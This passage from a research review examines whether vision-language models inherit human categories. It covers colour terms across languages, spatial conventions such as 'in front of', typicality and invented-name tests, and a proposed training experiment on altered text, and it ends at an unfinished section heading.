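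Real boundaries are rarely completely arbitrary. Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Colour in Translation* that Greek and Lithuanian also have two basic words for blue, so this may be a fairly natural place to divide colors. If the boundary had a probability of 0.2 under the convergence view instead of 0.05, the ratio would fall to 3. The exact position of a boundary is therefore better evidence than its existence.

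This ratio also leaves out the word-use view, which predicts language-specific names as strongly as the inheritance view does. Naming evidence can count against the convergence view, but only a test of how models group things can distinguish the word-use view from the inheritance view.

### Russian blues

In 2023, Marjieh and colleagues compared how GPT-4 and people name 330 color samples in English and Russian. People saw the colors, while GPT-4 received each one as a computer code. Both chose from 15 names in the language of the question, a list the researchers got by asking GPT-4 for basic colors. The table shows how many samples had each Russian name as their most common answer:

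| Name | GPT-4 | Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| *Siniy* (dark blue) | 18 | 29 |
| *Goluboy* (light blue) | 33 | 26 |
| *Fioletovy* (violet) | 27 | 32 |
| *Lilovy* (lilac) | 20 | 18 |

The two blue words together covered a similar number of samples, 51 for GPT-4 and 55 for people. But people used *siniy* for slightly more than half of these, and GPT-4 used it for about a third. GPT-4 apparently had both categories but put the boundary in a different place.

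The researchers also scored how closely GPT-4's overall division of the colors matched people's, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian. Results from separate experiments with English speakers matched each other at 0.73 to 0.75, so GPT-4 was below this human benchmark in both languages, and only slightly lower in Russian than in English.

The codes were the same in both languages, so the language of the question must have caused the difference in names. This is hard to explain if the model merely translates one set of color names. However, the Russian list already contained both blue words, so GPT-4 needed to know only that *goluboy* is the lighter one, a fact found in any dictionary. GPT-4 also saw no colors in this test, so the result shows what a model can learn about Russian color names from text, not how a VLM categorizes the colors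 it sees.

### Color names in ten languages

*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* comes closer to answering this question, because its models received images and could answer freely. The researchers showed them 957 plain squares, each a different color, and asked "What would you call this color?" 100 times per color. The abstract mentions five models, but the methods and tables list six, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

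In English, all the models used the same 21 color terms, which made up 67.7% of their answers. These are the eleven basic English color terms plus peach, magenta, lavender, teal, turquoise, olive, maroon, tan, coral and beige. People also use many non-basic names, so comparing the models' terms with only the eleven basic ones makes their color naming look less human than it is.

Mylonas and colleagues collected 70,052 free answers to 600 color samples and worked out the smallest set of names that covers every color. The set has 47 names in American English, 32 in both British English and Greek, 27 in French, and only 7 in Himba, a language of Namibia. All 21 of the models' shared terms are on the American list, but lavender, tan and coral are missing from the British one. The models' English may therefore be specifically American, although the American list is longer and so more likely to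 include any given word.

The VLM study then put the same question in nine other languages and counted the terms that every model used:

| Language | Shared terms |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 22 |
| English | 21 |
| Spanish | 13 |
| German | 9 |
| Russian | 8 |
| Italian, Portuguese | 7 each |
| French, Japanese, Korean | 6 each |

The study attributes the gap to training data, which the researchers did not examine. The explanation is plausible because five of the six models come from Chinese developers, who tend to train mainly on Chinese and English. Even related languages, such as Spanish and French, got different results.

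These counts are also a poor measure of a model's color vocabulary, because a word makes the list only if every model uses it. If each of six models independently had a 90% chance of using a term, all six would use it only 53% of the time. At 80%, the figure is 26%. The shared French terms are blue, gray, brown, pink, red and violet. Green is missing, even though the models mentioned it more than any other color in French. The Portuguese list has "light green" but not plain "green". The researchers acknowledge that the counts depend on which models they include.

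So the short lists show that the models agree less about names in French than in English, but not whether each model uses French categories or English ones. A model that simply translated its English categories would have about 21 French terms, and six models that did so consistently would share most of them. The Italian list includes *azzurro*, a word for lighter blues with no exact counterpart among the basic English terms, which suggests that the models picked up some Italian naming habits. But the study doesn't compare the models with Italian speakers naming the same samples.

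The researchers also compared four sizes of InternVL, a family of models that pairs the same type of image encoder with language backbones of different sizes. The 21 shared terms made up 73% of answers from the model with 1 billion parameters, 60% at 8 billion and 79% at 14 billion. "Brown" fell from 10% of answers at 1 billion to 3% at 8 billion. Names for the same colors therefore depend considerably on the backbone, though they don't change steadily as it grows. This is evidence against the idea that the image alone determines the name. It doesn't show that a particular language's text caused the difference, because the experiment varied the backbone's size and not the language of its training text.

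### One blue for every language

Mylonas and colleagues found something closer to a single set of categories in Claude Sonnet 4. They had the model translate 138 color names and then give the best example of each translated name as a mixture of red, green and blue light. Claude gave mostly the same mixture for corresponding words in different languages. It gave pure blue, with no red or green, for English "blue", French *bleu* and Greek *ble*, although speakers of these languages differ on the best example.

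Claude's errors suggest that this pattern, which looks like English dominance, has another source. Its colors differed from the ones people chose by an average of 16.9 for American English, 16.9 for French, 18.6 for Greek and 28.1 for Himba, on a scale where a difference above 10 is very large. If Claude had used American speakers' categories for every language, its American answers should have been much more accurate than its French ones. It may instead have learned the color codes of web design, in which "blue" by itself means pure blue. These codes are also a human convention, but they don't reflect what English speakers consider a typical blue.

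The procedure also made identical answers more likely. Claude gave its examples in the same chat where it had just translated the words, so it could easily have reused the color of the original word. The test used no images, and asking for the best example of a color doesn't show where the category ends.

### In front of the ball

Spatial words offer a better test, because languages use them differently, and the picture alone doesn't show which use is right. A ball has no front, for example, so each language needs a convention for what "in front of the ball" means. English speakers treat the ball as if it faced them, but keep their own left and right. Tamil speakers also treat it as facing them, but reverse left and right. Hausa speakers treat it as facing the same way they do, so its front is on the far side.

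Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, tested which convention VLMs follow. They rendered scenes in which one object moves around another in steps of 10 degrees, and asked questions such as "Is the red ball in front of the blue ball?" Under a given convention, the ideal probability of a "yes" is

(cos θ + 1) / 2,

where θ is the angle between the object's position and the direction in the question. It is 1 for an object directly in front, 0.5 for one at the side and 0 for one directly behind. The researchers rescaled each model's probabilities and calculated the typical distance from this curve. In English, six of the nine models clearly fitted the English convention best, and the other three had no clear preference.

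They then tested GPT-4o in 109 languages, using only the four main directions. For English, Tamil and Hausa, the errors (out of 100) were as follows:

| Convention | "In front" means | "Left" means | Error in English | Error in Tamil | Error in Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Nearer the viewer | The viewer's left | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Tamil | Nearer the viewer | The viewer's right | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
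| Hausa | Farther from the viewer | The viewer's left | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |

GPT-4o's answers fitted the English convention best in all three languages, though less closely in Tamil and Hausa than in English. Its Tamil and Hausa answers fitted those languages' own conventions only slightly better than its English answers did.

These results call for caution because the researchers used Google's translation service to write the prompts and took the human conventions from earlier fieldwork without testing speakers on these pictures. Hausa also permits the English reading of "front", though speakers favor it less. More seriously, the multilingual test used objects that have their own fronts, such as cars and dogs, while the Tamil and Hausa conventions apply to objects that don't. Speakers of either language might describe a car's surroundings from the car's point of view. Repeating the test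 with the two balls would be fairer.

The English convention is available for models to learn. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022) examined 616 true English statements about what is to the left or right in photographs. The writer used the viewer's left and right in 84% of them and the object's own in 11%. The paper also notes that speakers of Standard Australian English prefer the viewer's standpoint, while speakers of Aboriginal English prefer the object's. Communities that share the same words can therefore follow different conventions, so the convention a model follows is good evidence of whose usage it has learned.

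### What an English pattern would mean

If a model gives the English answer in Hausa, it has probably inherited a human convention from English speakers rather than Hausa speakers. In that case, the earlier test of inheritance would show that changing how writers use the word for "front" in the Hausa training text has little effect on the model's Hausa answers, while changing how they use it in the English text alters its answers in both languages. Anyone who claims that models inherit "human categories" therefore has to specify which language's speakers those categories come from.

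Lee and colleagues suggest that translated training data could cause this. Developers often train multilingual VLMs on captions machine-translated from English. If an English speaker writes "a dog in front of a tree" and a program translates it into Hausa, the Hausa caption keeps the English categorization, even though a Hausa speaker might say the dog is behind the tree. Captions written by native speakers would differ from translated ones, since Berger and Ponti found that speakers of closely related or neighboring languages tend to mention more of the same things in a picture than speakers of distant languages do.

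People can also carry conventions from one language to another. Spanish has the same convention as English, and Lee and colleagues cite research which found that native speakers of Indigenous languages who were more proficient in Spanish used that convention more often in their own language. A model that mixes languages may therefore be learning as people do, like a bilingual with far more practice in one language than in the other.

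The convergence view can also explain a uniform pattern, since a model that took its categories from the structure of the world would give the same answer in every language. The evidence for inheritance is that the uniform answer matches English in cases where languages disagree. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.9 under inheritance from English text, and 1/3 under convergence, which favors none of the three conventions. The likelihood ratio is then only 2.7. Testing more languages doesn't raise it, because all the answers may come from the same tendency, in which case 109 languages count as roughly one observation. Testing more unrelated conventions would raise it. If the model followed English on three of these, each with the same ratio, the combined ratio would be 2.7³, or about 20.

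Lee and colleagues also suggest that people naturally describe pictures on a screen from their own standpoint. This could explain why GPT-4o takes the viewer's position in nearly every language, but not why "front" should mean the nearer side.

Models also make mistakes that don't come from English. *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared how VLMs and people choose between words such as "this" and "that" as an object gets farther away. No model matched people, and the models seldom used the Japanese and Korean words for distant things. English also has a word for distant things, so English usage alone would not lead a model to avoid the Japanese and Korean ones. A lack of training data may be a better explanation.

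For the same reason, a poor match with one language's speakers is not enough to show English influence. In *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations*, Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara (2024) asked models in Japanese which words go with 17 colors, with ten words to choose from in each category, such as taste or emotion. Even GPT-4o, when shown the colors, picked the most popular answer among more than 10,000 Japanese participants only about half the time (guessing would give 10%). Its other answers might match English speakers' choices, but the study had no English speakers for comparison.

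### Boundaries without names

None of these results shows that a VLM groups images by a particular language's category boundaries. A model could apply *goluboy* and *siniy* correctly and still treat the two blues as no more different than light and dark shades of any other color.

In people, color names seem to have some effect on color perception. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which speakers of a language with separate words for two colors told those colors apart faster. Psychologists call the general effect categorical perception, which *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* (2018) defines as seeing members of different categories as less alike, or members of the same category as more alike, than their physical features suggest.

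The same definition works for a model. Take two pairs of blues with equal physical differences, one pair on either side of the Russian boundary and the other entirely within *siniy*. If d is the difference that the model perceives, measured without asking for a name, the effect of Russian is

[d(across) − d(within)] in Russian − [d(across) − d(within)] in English.

Suppose the model rates the pair across the boundary as 30 points apart in Russian and 22 in English, and the other pair as 20 apart in both. The gap between the two pairs is 10 points in Russian and 2 in English, so the effect is 8 points. If the effect were zero but the model still used the Russian names correctly, that would suggest it had learned the words without the grouping.

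Existing work comes close to this test but does not carry it out. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared how six models represent similarities among the same colors described in different languages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement between languages averaged 0.56 to 0.71 at the models' input and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. The researchers conclude that later layers represent more language-specific information. But a model that represents Portuguese poorly would also produce a mismatch with English, so the mismatch would be evidence of inherited categories only if it followed the differences between Portuguese and English speakers. One of the six models was a VLM, but it also received only descriptions, and the study did not test the boundary between the Russian blues.

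Chakraborty and colleagues used pictures of two colored shapes, such as a cone and a cube. A text in one language said which item each color went with, and a question, often in another language, asked which item went with one of the shapes. To answer, the model had to find the shape's color in the picture and match it to a color word. A 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA was right 99.5% of the time when everything was in English and 90% with a Mandarin text and an Arabic question. The average gap in log probability between the right and wrong items fell from 5.45 to 2.80, which corresponds to the right item being about 230 times as probable in the first case and 16 times in the second. Combinations of related languages stayed close to the English figure.

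The model appears to link color words in different languages to similar colors, though the link is weaker when the languages are very different. Part of this weakening is unrelated to categories, because Arabic prompts also took more tokens and 12% of them exceeded the model's limit. The test used shapes in six easily distinguished colors, such as red and yellow, and included no pair of colors that one language names separately and another covers with a single word.

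Text-based evidence on grouping is no clearer. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) tested whether models adopt a more Chinese style of thinking when prompted in Chinese. They did not reliably do so, and the paper suggests that how a model relates concepts may stay largely the same whatever the prompt's language. If that also holds for object categories, changing the language of a question would change the names a model uses but not most of its groupings.

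In a model like LLaVA, the image encoder's vectors don't depend on the question, so any effect of the question's language has to arise in the language-model backbone. But an encoder trained on captions could already have learned the category boundaries of the captions' language. If most of the captions were in English, the encoder would group images by English categories whatever language the question was in.

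Containers would suit a test of this because speakers of different languages name them differently but sort them similarly. However, no published experiment seems to have given a VLM the 192 pictures of containers that Dutch and French speakers named. For other objects, researchers first need comparable pictures. Kučerová and List (*Everybody Likes to Sleep*, 2025) linked 17 sets of object-naming data from 30 languages and found only one concept, "bed", in all of them. Forty-two concepts appeared in at least 15 of the sets, including some at the same level as "dog", such as "cat", "horse" and "duck". That would be enough to start comparing a model's names with those of speakers of many languages.

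## What a model's answers can show about how it categorises

Even if a model named every picture as most speakers of its language do, it might have arrived at the names differently. Psychologists have the same difficulty because they also infer people's categories from behavior, but some of their methods are harder to apply to a model.

### Three levels of explanation

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level the physical parts that carry out those steps. When a VLM names a spaniel in a picture, the problem might be to produce the word a captioner would most likely use. The model could reach the same answer, "dog", by comparing the picture with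 an average dog, by comparing it with many stored examples, or by linking visual details directly to words.

A model's answers are fairly good evidence at the computational level, especially since researchers know what developers trained the model to do. At the algorithmic level, researchers need tests in which different methods would lead to different answers. Answers alone can't establish the implementation. Even if a pattern of activity inside the model always accompanies pictures of dogs, the model may not use it to answer, so researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the answer changes.

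Ku and colleagues describe how GPT-4, when counting the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29. This is presumably because people write "30" more often. A researcher who tested only lists of 30 letters would have concluded that GPT-4 counts well.

Models with equal scores can also have different categories. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) reanalyzed experiments in which 520 adults saw one or three examples of an invented word and then chose other pictures it could name. Vera also built artificial learners that accepted any picture whose image-encoder vector was close enough to the average vector of the examples. Two of these learners accepted the same share of related pictures, but not the same ones. To detect such differences, researchers need to compare answers picture by picture.

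They can also change the examples. After three examples of one narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, adults extended the word to 1.1% of the pictures that shared only a superordinate category with them. After three varied examples, such as three different animals, they extended it to 77.5%. That is a rise of 76 percentage points, and the largest rise for any learner with a single distance cutoff was 67. The gap is only about one picture in 12, so it is modest evidence that people were not using a single cutoff. Vera also found that distances in a network with random weights predicted the adults' choices, though less strongly than those in most trained encoders, so a correlation with human choices doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

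A model's answers can rule out some of the ways it might categorise, and its mistakes are often more useful for this than its correct answers. When VLMs describe several objects at once, they sometimes give one object's colour to another, more often when the objects share features. People make similar mistakes in memory experiments. Ku and colleagues take this as a sign that VLMs and people both process several objects at once and represent them by features that can get mixed up.

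### Substitutes for response time

People confirm that a picture shows a dog faster than they confirm that it shows an animal or a spaniel. Response time has no obvious equivalent in a model, because a model runs through the same layers for every token, however hard the question is.

The simplest substitute is the probability that the model gives to an answer. But "dog" may have a high probability only because the word is common, and the final probability leaves out how the model got there. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, therefore converted a language model's vectors into word probabilities after every layer, as if each layer were the last. For a whale, they could then calculate

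Δ(ℓ) = log p(mammal) − log p(fish), both measured at layer ℓ.

A four-layer model with the values −1, −2, 0.5 and 3 would favor "fish" in its first two layers and then switch to "mammal". The researchers compared such results with those of an earlier experiment, in which 108 people chose between two categories for 19 animals while a computer recorded their mouse movements. Six of the animals were atypical, such as the whale.

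Across several kinds of question, the models generally reached the right answer in later layers when there was a tempting wrong one. Measures that drew on all the layers often improved predictions of people's response times and mouse movements, compared with the final probabilities alone. For the animals, however, larger models predicted human behavior less well than smaller ones. These models read only text, but Hu and colleagues found that measures across layers also improved predictions of human behavior from two image classifiers. They did not test a VLM.

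Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used the number of reasoning tokens to measure effort. The models had to say whether a picture contained a red letter T. People find it quickly among black Ts however many there are, but among red Ls and black Ts they take longer as the number of letters grows. Similarly, GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each added letter in the harder search when the red T was present, and almost no more in the easier one. Over 16 matched conditions, its token counts correlated at 0.73 with human response times.

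The match did not hold when there was no red T. People then need more extra time per letter (25.7 milliseconds, compared with 9.2 when the target is present), whereas GPT-5.5 used fewer extra tokens per letter (2.9, compared with 5.0). Claude Opus 4.8 typically used only about five tokens in total, so its token counts provide little evidence about effort.

Wick did not test category names. A researcher could ask whether a picture shows an animal, a dog or a spaniel, and compare how many reasoning tokens each question takes. The model might write more about spaniels just because there is more to say about them, so the researcher would also need to check accuracy and give every question the same token limit. Token counts can be useful even if they don't behave like human response times. If a model consistently needed the fewest reasoning tokens for names like "dog", even when the broader category's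 name is more common, word frequency would be a poor explanation.

Some classic experiments don't need a substitute for response time. Rosch and colleagues, for example, flashed masked pictures and measured people's accuracy. Researchers could similarly give a VLM noisy pictures and test whether the cue "chair" helps it more than "furniture" does.

### Memorized examples and invented names

Robins and penguins are stock examples in writing about typicality, and the classic ratings are decades old, so a model may have learned the ratings from its training text. If it has, its agreement with them shows only that it remembers them, not that its category of birds is graded. There seems to be no direct test of whether VLMs have memorized these ratings, but Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a similar problem with other tests. In *Mirage*, they report that merely mentioning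 a dataset's name made models significantly more accurate on it. They suggest that the models had learned the dataset's patterns from its public training questions and from test questions that leaked into their training data.

Researchers can check for memorization by collecting new ratings for items that no published list contains, or by inventing the objects. In *Blocks as Probes*, Fu, Wan and colleagues (2024) created 9,504 objects by joining two simple shapes, then defined categories by rules such as having a red cube as the larger part. People and models saw examples from two categories and had to classify a new object. People stayed accurate as the categories became more alike, while the models of the time got worse. Poor vision, rather than an inability to form categories, may have caused much of this decline. GPT-4V, for example, was right only 44% of the time about where the two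 shapes touched.

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of 90 things and gave each thing an invented name. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair, which they called a "blomwich"; 30 combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster; and 30 resembled nothing that exists. The researchers then altered each picture in up to 20 steps, for example by removing parts, deforming the shape or changing the texture.

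Five VLMs and 30 people rated whether the original and the altered object could share the name, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The people gave 2,400 ratings in total. People and models largely agreed on which changes matter. Adding or removing parts lowered ratings the most, followed by deforming the shape, while new colors and backgrounds mattered much less. Rank correlations between model and human ratings ranged from about 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the model and the type of change.

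But the models extended the names too far. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's ratings averaged below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. People eventually rated the unfamiliar objects two points lower than the familiar ones, but the models rated both groups about the same. So despite the high correlation, people and models differed greatly in where they drew the boundary.

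Some of this difference may come from a habit of agreeing. Tür and colleagues gave one of the models, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of completely different objects, and it still gave a rating of 6 to 30% of them. If a model agrees with a share g of all questions whatever the picture shows, and its observed rate of agreement is a, a simple correction is

(a − g) / (1 − g).

If g is 30%, the correction lowers an agreement rate of 80% to 71%. Researchers can make this correction only if they include objects that the name obviously doesn't fit.

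The results also depended on the measure. When the models had to supply the name themselves, some used the invented name about equally often however much the object had changed. In the three open models, the researchers could also measure the probability the model gave the invented name, and this fell as the object changed more. A test that recorded only the names the models chose would have missed this.

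The models were less likely to use an invented name for a familiar object, and GPT-4o Mini strongly favoured the ordinary word. Children likewise resist a second name for something they can already name. But a model may do this because the ordinary name is far more probable.

Teaching a model names by further training can change how it represents the things named. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), researchers trained VLMs to name unfamiliar shapes with random codes, people's names or ordinary words such as "cup". After this training, the researchers could identify the shapes more accurately from a Qwen model's internal vectors. Tür and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the names in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

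Invented objects can't fully replace familiar ones, because they test how a model forms a new category, and the dispute about inheritance also concerns categories the model already has, such as dogs. Tür and colleagues tested altered versions of one object rather than a hierarchy, so their results have no bearing on the basic level.

### A request for few words

Sawyer and colleagues asked for a description "in minimal words". Suppose a model considers "cocker spaniel" slightly better than "dog", with probabilities of 55% and 45%, and the request makes it choose the name w with the highest value of

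log p(w) − λ n(w),

where n(w) is the number of words in the name and λ is the cost of each word. The difference between the log probabilities is 0.2, so any λ above 0.2 makes the model answer "dog". Even mild pressure to be brief could therefore look like a preference for the basic level.

Sawyer and colleagues' reason for using the prompt makes this more of a problem. They wanted the model to give the description that carries the most information for its length, and they also believe that basic-level names carry a lot of information. They may therefore have asked the model for the property they were trying to detect.

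To check this, researchers could vary the request, asking for one word, a full sentence or the most exact name. They could also use subordinate names that are no longer than the basic-level ones, such as "pug", "crow" and "rose". If the model still gave "dog", "bird" and "flower", length couldn't be the reason, though word frequency might be.

Brevity also can't easily explain why a model says "dog" rather than "animal", since both are single words. And when people name things, they rarely want to say more than they need to, so a preference that a model shows only in short answers may still resemble the human one.

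### Before and after post-training

Post-training can change which words a model prefers. Xie and Alanwar cite research on words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". Neither the design of the models nor their training data explained the overuse, and a later study of a Llama model linked it more directly to learning from human feedback. Xie and Alanwar also cite a finding that this kind of training makes a model's concepts less diverse. Post-training could also affect how often a model uses the word "dog", although neither finding concerns the names of objects in pictures.

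Post-training can also hide associations. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 had to assign words to "Julia" or "Ben". It often assigned "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "office" and "salary" to Ben. But when it was asked directly whether women are poor managers, its response was a warning against stereotypes. A model's answers to direct questions about a category may similarly reflect what developers rewarded.

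*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares how much probability base models and their post-trained versions assign to responses that people gave. The base model predicted these responses better in nearly every comparison. The average difference was smaller for vision models (0.07) than for instruction-tuned models (0.11) or reasoning models (0.14).

This seems to conflict with the finding by Studdiford and colleagues that instruction tuning brings models' similarity judgments closer to people's. The measures may account for much of the conflict. Suppose that 80% of people say "dog" and 20% say "spaniel". A base model that reproduces those proportions has an average error of

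−(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.50.

A post-trained model that answers "dog" 99% of the time has an error of 0.93, although both models have the same most probable answer. It would look less human on this measure but not on one that records only the most probable answer. The 2026 paper questions whether such overconfidence is the full explanation, since it would not change the accuracy of the models' most probable answers.

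To find out when a preference for "dog" arises, researchers could give the base and post-trained versions of a VLM the same picture and compare the probabilities of all the possible names. Both versions should complete a neutral phrase, such as "a photo of a", which is fairer to base models than an instruction. If only the post-trained version preferred "dog", the preference would not have come from pretraining text or captions in any simple way. It could still have a human source, such as the people who rate a model's answers.

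### Answers that don't depend on the picture

A VLM can sometimes answer a question about a picture without using the picture. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used tests, and four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their original accuracy. Lan found in *Seeing without Looking* (2026) that several open VLMs did only slightly worse on a common test after losing much of the image information. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a model relies on visual detail when it classifies things.

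Pictures that contradict expectations are a better test. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used pictures edited to add or remove parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. People counted the parts correctly in 98.9% of the original pictures and 97.5% of the edited ones. The average accuracy of 16 VLMs fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, and in 77% of their mistakes on the edited pictures, they gave the usual number for that object. Warning the models that some pictures had been altered raised their accuracy by only about four points.

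Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the wording was not the cause. The models apparently recognized the parrot in the picture and then answered from what they had learned about parrots. In one sense, this is evidence that they have categories, because people also use categories to infer what they haven't checked. But a question about whether a pictured bird has wings may therefore test only what the model has learned about birds.

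Models fall back on expectations more often in some subjects than in others. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the expected but wrong answer for 84.5% of altered pictures in counting questions and 14.5% in questions about industry.

Xie and Alanwar studied the conflict between text and pictures more directly. They showed six VLMs a marker on a ruler and a sentence that placed the marker within a slightly different range. The models relied more on the picture when it was clear and the sentence was vague, but less consistently than an ideal observer would. Between 39% and 78% of their answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence.

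In another experiment, the researchers recolored objects to make, for example, a purple banana. The models reported the color shown in 64–79% of the clear pictures. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. For five of the six models, naming the object had a larger relative effect when the researchers removed color from the picture.

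Researchers can check whether a model relies on expectations by asking it the same question with the picture, without it, and with one that contradicts the expected answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses paired questions about recolored objects, asking what color a strawberry is in the picture and what color strawberries usually are. The analysis includes only cases in which the model answered both questions correctly, so it could evidently identify both the pictured color and the usual one.

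Free naming is less open to this problem than most tests. A request to describe the main subject contains no hint that the answer is "anteater", so a model that names hundreds of different things correctly must be using the pictures. Typicality ratings and questions about properties are more open to it, because a model may be able to respond to both from the category's name, without using the picture.

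### Behavioral evidence and the inheritance claim

People also try to guess what an experimenter wants, remember famous examples and use different strategies for the same task. Psychologists could still identify the basic level largely from behavior, because it stood out in tasks with different weaknesses. The same approach can work for models, and with closed models it is often the only one outside researchers have. A request for brevity can't explain how a model groups pictures without naming them, and memorized ratings don't help it with a newly invented object. If a model favored the same level in all these tests, a shared category would explain this better than a separate accident in each. But if a model could pass every test by silently naming the picture, running ten of them would add little to running one.

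Even then, researchers could show inheritance only by giving these tests to models trained on different text. The table lists which version of the claim each test could then support:

| Test | Names | Groupings | Ways of processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free naming with several prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Odd-one-out choices with pictures | No | Yes | No |
| Extending invented names | No | Yes, if the model also rejects unrelated objects | Partly, from which changes matter |
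| Inferring unseen properties | No | Yes, if the wording doesn't give the answer away | Partly, from the mistakes |
| Cues for noisy pictures | No | Partly | Partly |
| Reasoning tokens or layer-by-layer probabilities | No | No | Partly, alongside accuracy |

No test in the table can fully establish the claim about processing. To do that, researchers would also have to find the proposed process inside the model, alter it and get the change in behavior that the account of human processing predicts.

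## An experiment that could decide between the views

Nobody appears to have trained VLMs on identical pictures but on text with different categories, so the design that follows is a proposal.

### Training models on altered text

Linguists already use a similar method on language models, called filtered-corpus training or controlled rearing. They train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with some feature removed or changed, then compare what the two learn.

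Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, used this method to study how language models learn phrases like "a beautiful five days". They trained small models on about 100 million words, and the models ranked the correct phrase above all four corrupted versions about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. When the researchers removed all 2,448 examples they had found and trained new models, those models still did so 47% of the time. The rate fell further when the researchers also removed related phrases, such as "a few days is all we need".

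They also replaced the real phrases with scrambled ones, such as "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on this text scored only 37% on the scrambled pattern, lower than other models scored on the real pattern without ever seeing it. The rest of the text presumably still supported the real word order. Similarly, replacing the word "dog" may have little effect if the rest of the text still describes dogs as one kind of thing.

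### Three sets of text

The experiment needs about 60 basic categories, each with several kinds that people can tell apart in photographs. Suppose writers of the ordinary text call a dog "dog" 80% of the time and name its breed the other 20%.

The subordinate text reverses these proportions. It keeps some uses of "dog", because a model can't output a word that never appears in its training text. In captions, the breed comes from the picture's label. In documents without pictures, a program assigns each dog a breed and uses it throughout the document. General statements such as "Dogs bark" become sentences about spaniels, terriers and other breeds.

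The third text replaces the 60 basic names with invented words that group things regardless of how they look. "Tal" might cover spaniels, barn owls and teapots, while terriers come under another word. The writers also have to treat tals as a real kind, using phrases like "teapots and other tals" and mentioning owls as the standard example. They could also have customs about tals, such as never lending one, since a custom can apply to any group of things without contradicting the pictures, as a claim that all tals have feathers would.

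All three sets need the same images in the same order, and matching models should start from the same random weights. Any instructions used in post-training must also use the altered vocabulary.

The researchers have to train a new language backbone on each text, not just change the captions, because Xu and colleagues found that a backbone can supply categories that never accompanied a picture. A backbone trained on ordinary English would give all three models the ordinary category of dogs.

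The image encoder has to be trained without text for the same reason. A CLIP encoder would carry the categories of its original captions into every model. Xu and colleagues compared DINOv2 with SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and text, and found no significant difference in how well their VLMs recognized untaught hypernyms. But that test couldn't show whether captions had changed which pictures the encoder represents as similar. The researchers should also blur printed words in the pictures, since a bag labeled "dog food" would reveal the ordinary name.

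Freezing the encoder makes the results easier to interpret but favors the convergence view, because text then can't change the image vectors. A second version should start from the same encoder and let it continue learning during the caption stage.

### Predictions

Four measures would cover names and groupings: naming (by completing "a photo of a"), odd-one-out choices, typicality, and how far an invented property is generalized from one pictured thing to others.

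The last measure has to control for similarity, because Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) found in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* that models extend properties more readily between things that are both related in a hierarchy and similar. The researchers should therefore compare two pairs whose members are equally similar in the encoder's representations, with only one pair sharing a category word.

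Every measure except naming should come in two forms, one with pictures alone and one that also gives the names. For typicality, the version without names can use how often the model pairs a kind with other members of its category. The three views then make different predictions:

| Text | Measure | Word-use view | Inheritance view | Convergence view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Naming | "Dog" | "Dog" | "Dog" |
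| Ordinary | Other three | Human-like with names, by appearance without | Human-like in both forms | Human-like in both forms |
| Subordinate | Naming | Breed | Breed | Breed, or still "dog" on a strong version |
| Subordinate | Odd one out | Breeds pair less often, only with names | Breeds pair less often in both forms | No change |
| Subordinate | Typicality | Ranking of dogs weakens, only with names | Ranking weakens in both forms | No change |
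| Subordinate | New property | Spreads less between breeds, only with names | Spreads less in both forms | No change |
| Invented | Naming | "Tal" | "Tal" | "Tal", with more mistakes |
| Invented | Odd one out | Tals pair, only with names | Tals pair in both forms | Look-alikes pair in both forms |
| Invented | Typicality | Owl is the best tal, only with names | Owl is the best tal in both forms | Ranking follows appearance |
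| Invented | New property | Spreads among tals, only with names | Spreads among tals in both forms | Spreads among look-alikes |

How the model names pictures does little to distinguish the views, because all three are compatible with a model learning words from captions. If the training text affects only the names the model gives and its answers to questions that contain names, that supports the word-use view. If the text also affects how the model groups pictures when no names are given, that supports the inheritance view. If the groupings follow the images even when the question gives the names, that supports the convergence view.

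Pictures that a model names wrongly could help reveal silent naming. Suppose a model calls a certain spaniel a fox. It should extend the spaniel's new trait to foxes if it is silently naming the picture, and to other dogs if its grouping doesn't depend on the name.

### Problems to expect

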